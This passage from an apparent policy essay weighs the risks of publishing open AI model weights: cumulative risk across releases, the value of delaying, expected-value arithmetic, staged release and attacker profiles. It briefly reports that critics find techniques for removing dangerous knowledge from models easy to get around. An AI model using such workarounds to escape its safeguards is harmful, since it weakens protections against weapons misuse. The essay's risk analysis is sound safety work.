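The danger of comparing each model only with those already public is that small additions build up. If twenty successive releases each raise the yearly risk by 5 percent, the final risk is

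1.05^20 ≈ 2.7

times the original.

A single increase of 5 percent in the novices' success rate would be almost impossible to detect, because a trial like the one in Cambridge would need roughly 100,000 people in each group. Failing to find a difference between two successive models is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could raise risk to a dangerous level without any single large increase.

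A fixed baseline would help. If developers compared every model with those available on one agreed date, and stopped when the risk had risen by half, the ninth release in this example would be the first to exceed the limit. They would still have to estimate the risk, but the total increase is larger than any single step, so it is easier to detect. But all developers would need to accept the same date and limit. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call the comparison OpenAI used a "moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

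The multiplication can also exaggerate the risk. An attacker needs only one good model, so the twentieth model of equal ability may add almost nothing. Risk grows mainly when a new model is better than the best available one at a dangerous task, or makes the same ability much cheaper or easier to use. The number of releases is therefore a poor measure of danger. But a model can be average overall and still be the best at one task, so developers have to check each dangerous task separately.

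### When equal models are already public

A developer can reply that keeping its model private would achieve little if equally capable models are free to download. The House investigation gives this argument some support, since attackers can choose from the same wide range of capable open models as companies. DoorDash told the committees that it had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers and had used 25 families of Chinese models. The committees' chairs also said that American developers had not yet offered an alternative with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

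The value of withholding a model depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable one. Suppose that publishing the model would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Withholding it for ten years would avoid about one percentage point of risk if nobody else published an equal in that time. If somebody did so after five months, withholding it would avoid only about 0.04 points, or one twenty-fourth as much.

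A five-month delay is realistic for computer attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attack programs by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. By September, Fasano and colleagues found a similar ability in GLM-5.3. The defenders had used the interval to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Finding a vulnerability does not fix it, but the delay clearly had some value. As with a nuclear programme, a delay helps most when someone uses the time. Five months would give less protection against a biological attack if nobody used them to improve defences.

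The reply works well for a developer that is catching up, but not for one about to publish the first open model with a dangerous ability, because no equivalent model is publicly available. If developers can excuse such a release by saying that a rival would soon have done the same, each can justify its own release by what it expects the others to do.

That behaviour can also change. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some Chinese developers have tightened their licences for large commercial users. If fewer strong open models were available, an American company's decision to withhold one would matter more.

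The committees also say that federal investigators found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American closed models and copy the models' abilities. If this is an important source of Chinese progress, withholding weights delays rivals less than it seems to, because selling access to a closed model helps them catch up.

### An average that depends on the least likely view

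Even when a model has no public equal, experts may disagree widely about how much risk it would add. An invented example shows why the most likely answer can be a bad guide. A developer considers three views of how much publication would add to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and gives each a weight according to how likely it seems:

| View | Weight | Added yearly risk | Contribution to the average |
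|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Small effect | 30% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| Large effect | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average | | | 0.103% |

The average is about 0.1 percent a year, and 97 percent of it comes from the view that the developer thinks least likely. Someone who went by the most likely view would treat the model as harmless. They would be right, or nearly right, nine times out of ten, but would overlook the case that accounts for almost all the expected harm.

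The average is therefore only as reliable as the 10 percent weight. If that weight were 1 percent, with the other 9 percentage points moved to "no effect", the average would fall to 0.013 percent, about an eighth of the original. Few people can say whether an unlikely theory deserves a weight of 10 percent or 1 percent, so two developers who agree that a model is probably harmless could still differ by a factor of eight in their estimates of the expected damage.

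One objection is that anyone could block any technology by imagining a terrible enough outcome. A view should therefore be given weight only if its proponents can explain who would attack, what stops them now and how the model would change that. An added risk of 1 percent a year is not absurd by this standard, since Righetti estimated about that much for a strong AI system. But his estimate covered the effect of such AI in general, and a single release would usually add less.

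Unlikely benefits should be counted in the same way, because people who consider only the possible harms will withhold too much, and those who consider only the possible benefits will publish too much. If there were a one in ten chance that open models would speed up vaccines and other defences enough to give a 1 percent chance each year of preventing a similar catastrophe, that would cancel almost all of the expected harm.

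### When a trial is worth waiting for

The developer could also wait for better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and that publishing the model would bring benefits of $2 billion a year for ten years. Publishing would then bring an expected yearly gain of $2 billion if the model adds no risk, a gain of $1.9 billion if it adds a little, and a loss of $8 billion if it adds a lot. With the weights above, the average is a gain of $0.97 billion a year, or $9.7 billion over the decade. If the developer could only publish now or never, it should publish.

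Now suppose that the developer can hold the model back for a year and run a trial. During that year there are no benefits and no added risk. Afterwards it publishes unless the trial finds a large effect:

| Choice | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Never publish | $0 |
| Publish now | $9.7 billion |
| Wait for a perfect trial | $15.9 billion |
| Wait for a trial that detects a large effect half the time | $10.7 billion |
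| Wait for a trial that detects a large effect 36% of the time | $9.7 billion |

The two imperfect trials also give a false alarm one time in ten. Although publishing at once looks good on average, a perfect trial is well worth a delay of one year, and still worth a delay of four, because it lets the developer avoid the one case in which publishing is a disaster. The trial that detects a large effect half the time is worth waiting one year for, but not two. The weakest trial gains almost nothing. Its chance of detecting a large effect is 36 percent, the same as the Cambridge trial's chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds.

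Waiting is valuable mostly because released weights cannot be recalled. If the developer could recall them, it would publish at once, run the trial and withdraw the model if necessary. With a perfect trial, the expected gain would be $16.9 billion, compared with $9.7 billion for an irreversible release now.

Real trials are less informative than this example suggests, because they measure skill but not how many people would attempt an attack. Even a flawless laboratory trial could leave a developer unsure whether the added risk was 0.01 percent or 1 percent.

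The example also assumes that the developer's decision controls the risk. If a rival will publish an equal model within the year, a year's delay gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. The trial might still be worth running, since governments could strengthen other defences after a bad result, but the developer would have less reason to hold the model back during it. Waiting is most valuable when the model is clearly ahead of its public rivals, the evidence can arrive soon, and a bad result would stop the release.

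### Releasing in stages

Developers can release a model in stages instead of publishing it immediately or keeping it private, giving more people access over time while researchers look for problems. NTIA describes a version in which selected researchers receive the weights before the public does, and says that useful research at each stage can take weeks, months or sometimes years. But if one of those researchers leaks the weights, the public can get them before that research is finished.

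It is safer to offer the model as an online service first and publish the weights later. Many users would get most of the benefits immediately, and the developer could still change the safeguards or withdraw the model. The delay would most hurt those who need the weights themselves, such as a hospital that cannot send its records elsewhere or a researcher who wants to study the model's inner workings.

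A first stage without a catastrophe would not show that the model was safe, because a catastrophe would be unlikely in any one year even if the model added 1 percent to the risk. The developer could, however, learn from the service how often people ask for help with weapons. This would be some evidence of how many might attempt an attack, which is one of the weakest numbers in Righetti's model. The evidence would be imperfect because many such requests come from curious people or safety testers, and a careful attacker might wait for the weights.

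Özcan and colleagues propose conditions for release that become stricter as models become more capable. Developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks, and the weights of some future models might go only to verified users for approved purposes. These graduated conditions limit the main problem with demanding proof of safety, which is that it would block harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

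A reasonable rule would let developers publish models that are clearly less capable than those already available, as long as the total risk had not passed a fixed limit. If a model would be the first open one with an ability that might seriously help an attacker, the developer could offer it only as a service while trials were under way. Someone independent of the developer would have to decide which case applied. At present, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and no common standard exists to settle the disagreement.

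### Which attacker does a test represent?

Such a standard would have to specify what kind of attacker developers should worry about. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. Developers would write this description before running their tests, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial, so that they could not dismiss a worrying result afterwards by deciding that the attacker was unrealistic.

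The two studies of open models show why this would help. OpenAI imagined an attacker who knew how to retrain AI systems and had a large computing budget. Reflection AI's volunteers had no scientific education or laboratory, and they had only five hours. A reassuring result about one kind of user is weak evidence about the other, and neither resembles a trained biologist who downloads a model and works with it for a year. Profiles would make such gaps visible and could help developers choose which trial to run next.

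A complete profile of an attacker on Zhang's six attributes would not show how many such attackers exist, because it could describe thousands of people or nobody. The attributes also do not include the wish to cause harm.

### Strengthening the barriers that remain

A more direct response to uncertain barriers is to strengthen some of them. Changes to the model itself have had mixed results. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the training text from several biology collections, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar model trained without that reduction. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think it is too early to give up on other techniques for removing dangerous knowledge, though they report that critics find these techniques either easy to get around or harmful to useful abilities.

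Barriers outside the model also reduce the danger from models already in circulation, which nobody can withdraw. Özcan and her colleagues suggest closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA, for example. A government unsure about an open release could require these checks to be in place first.
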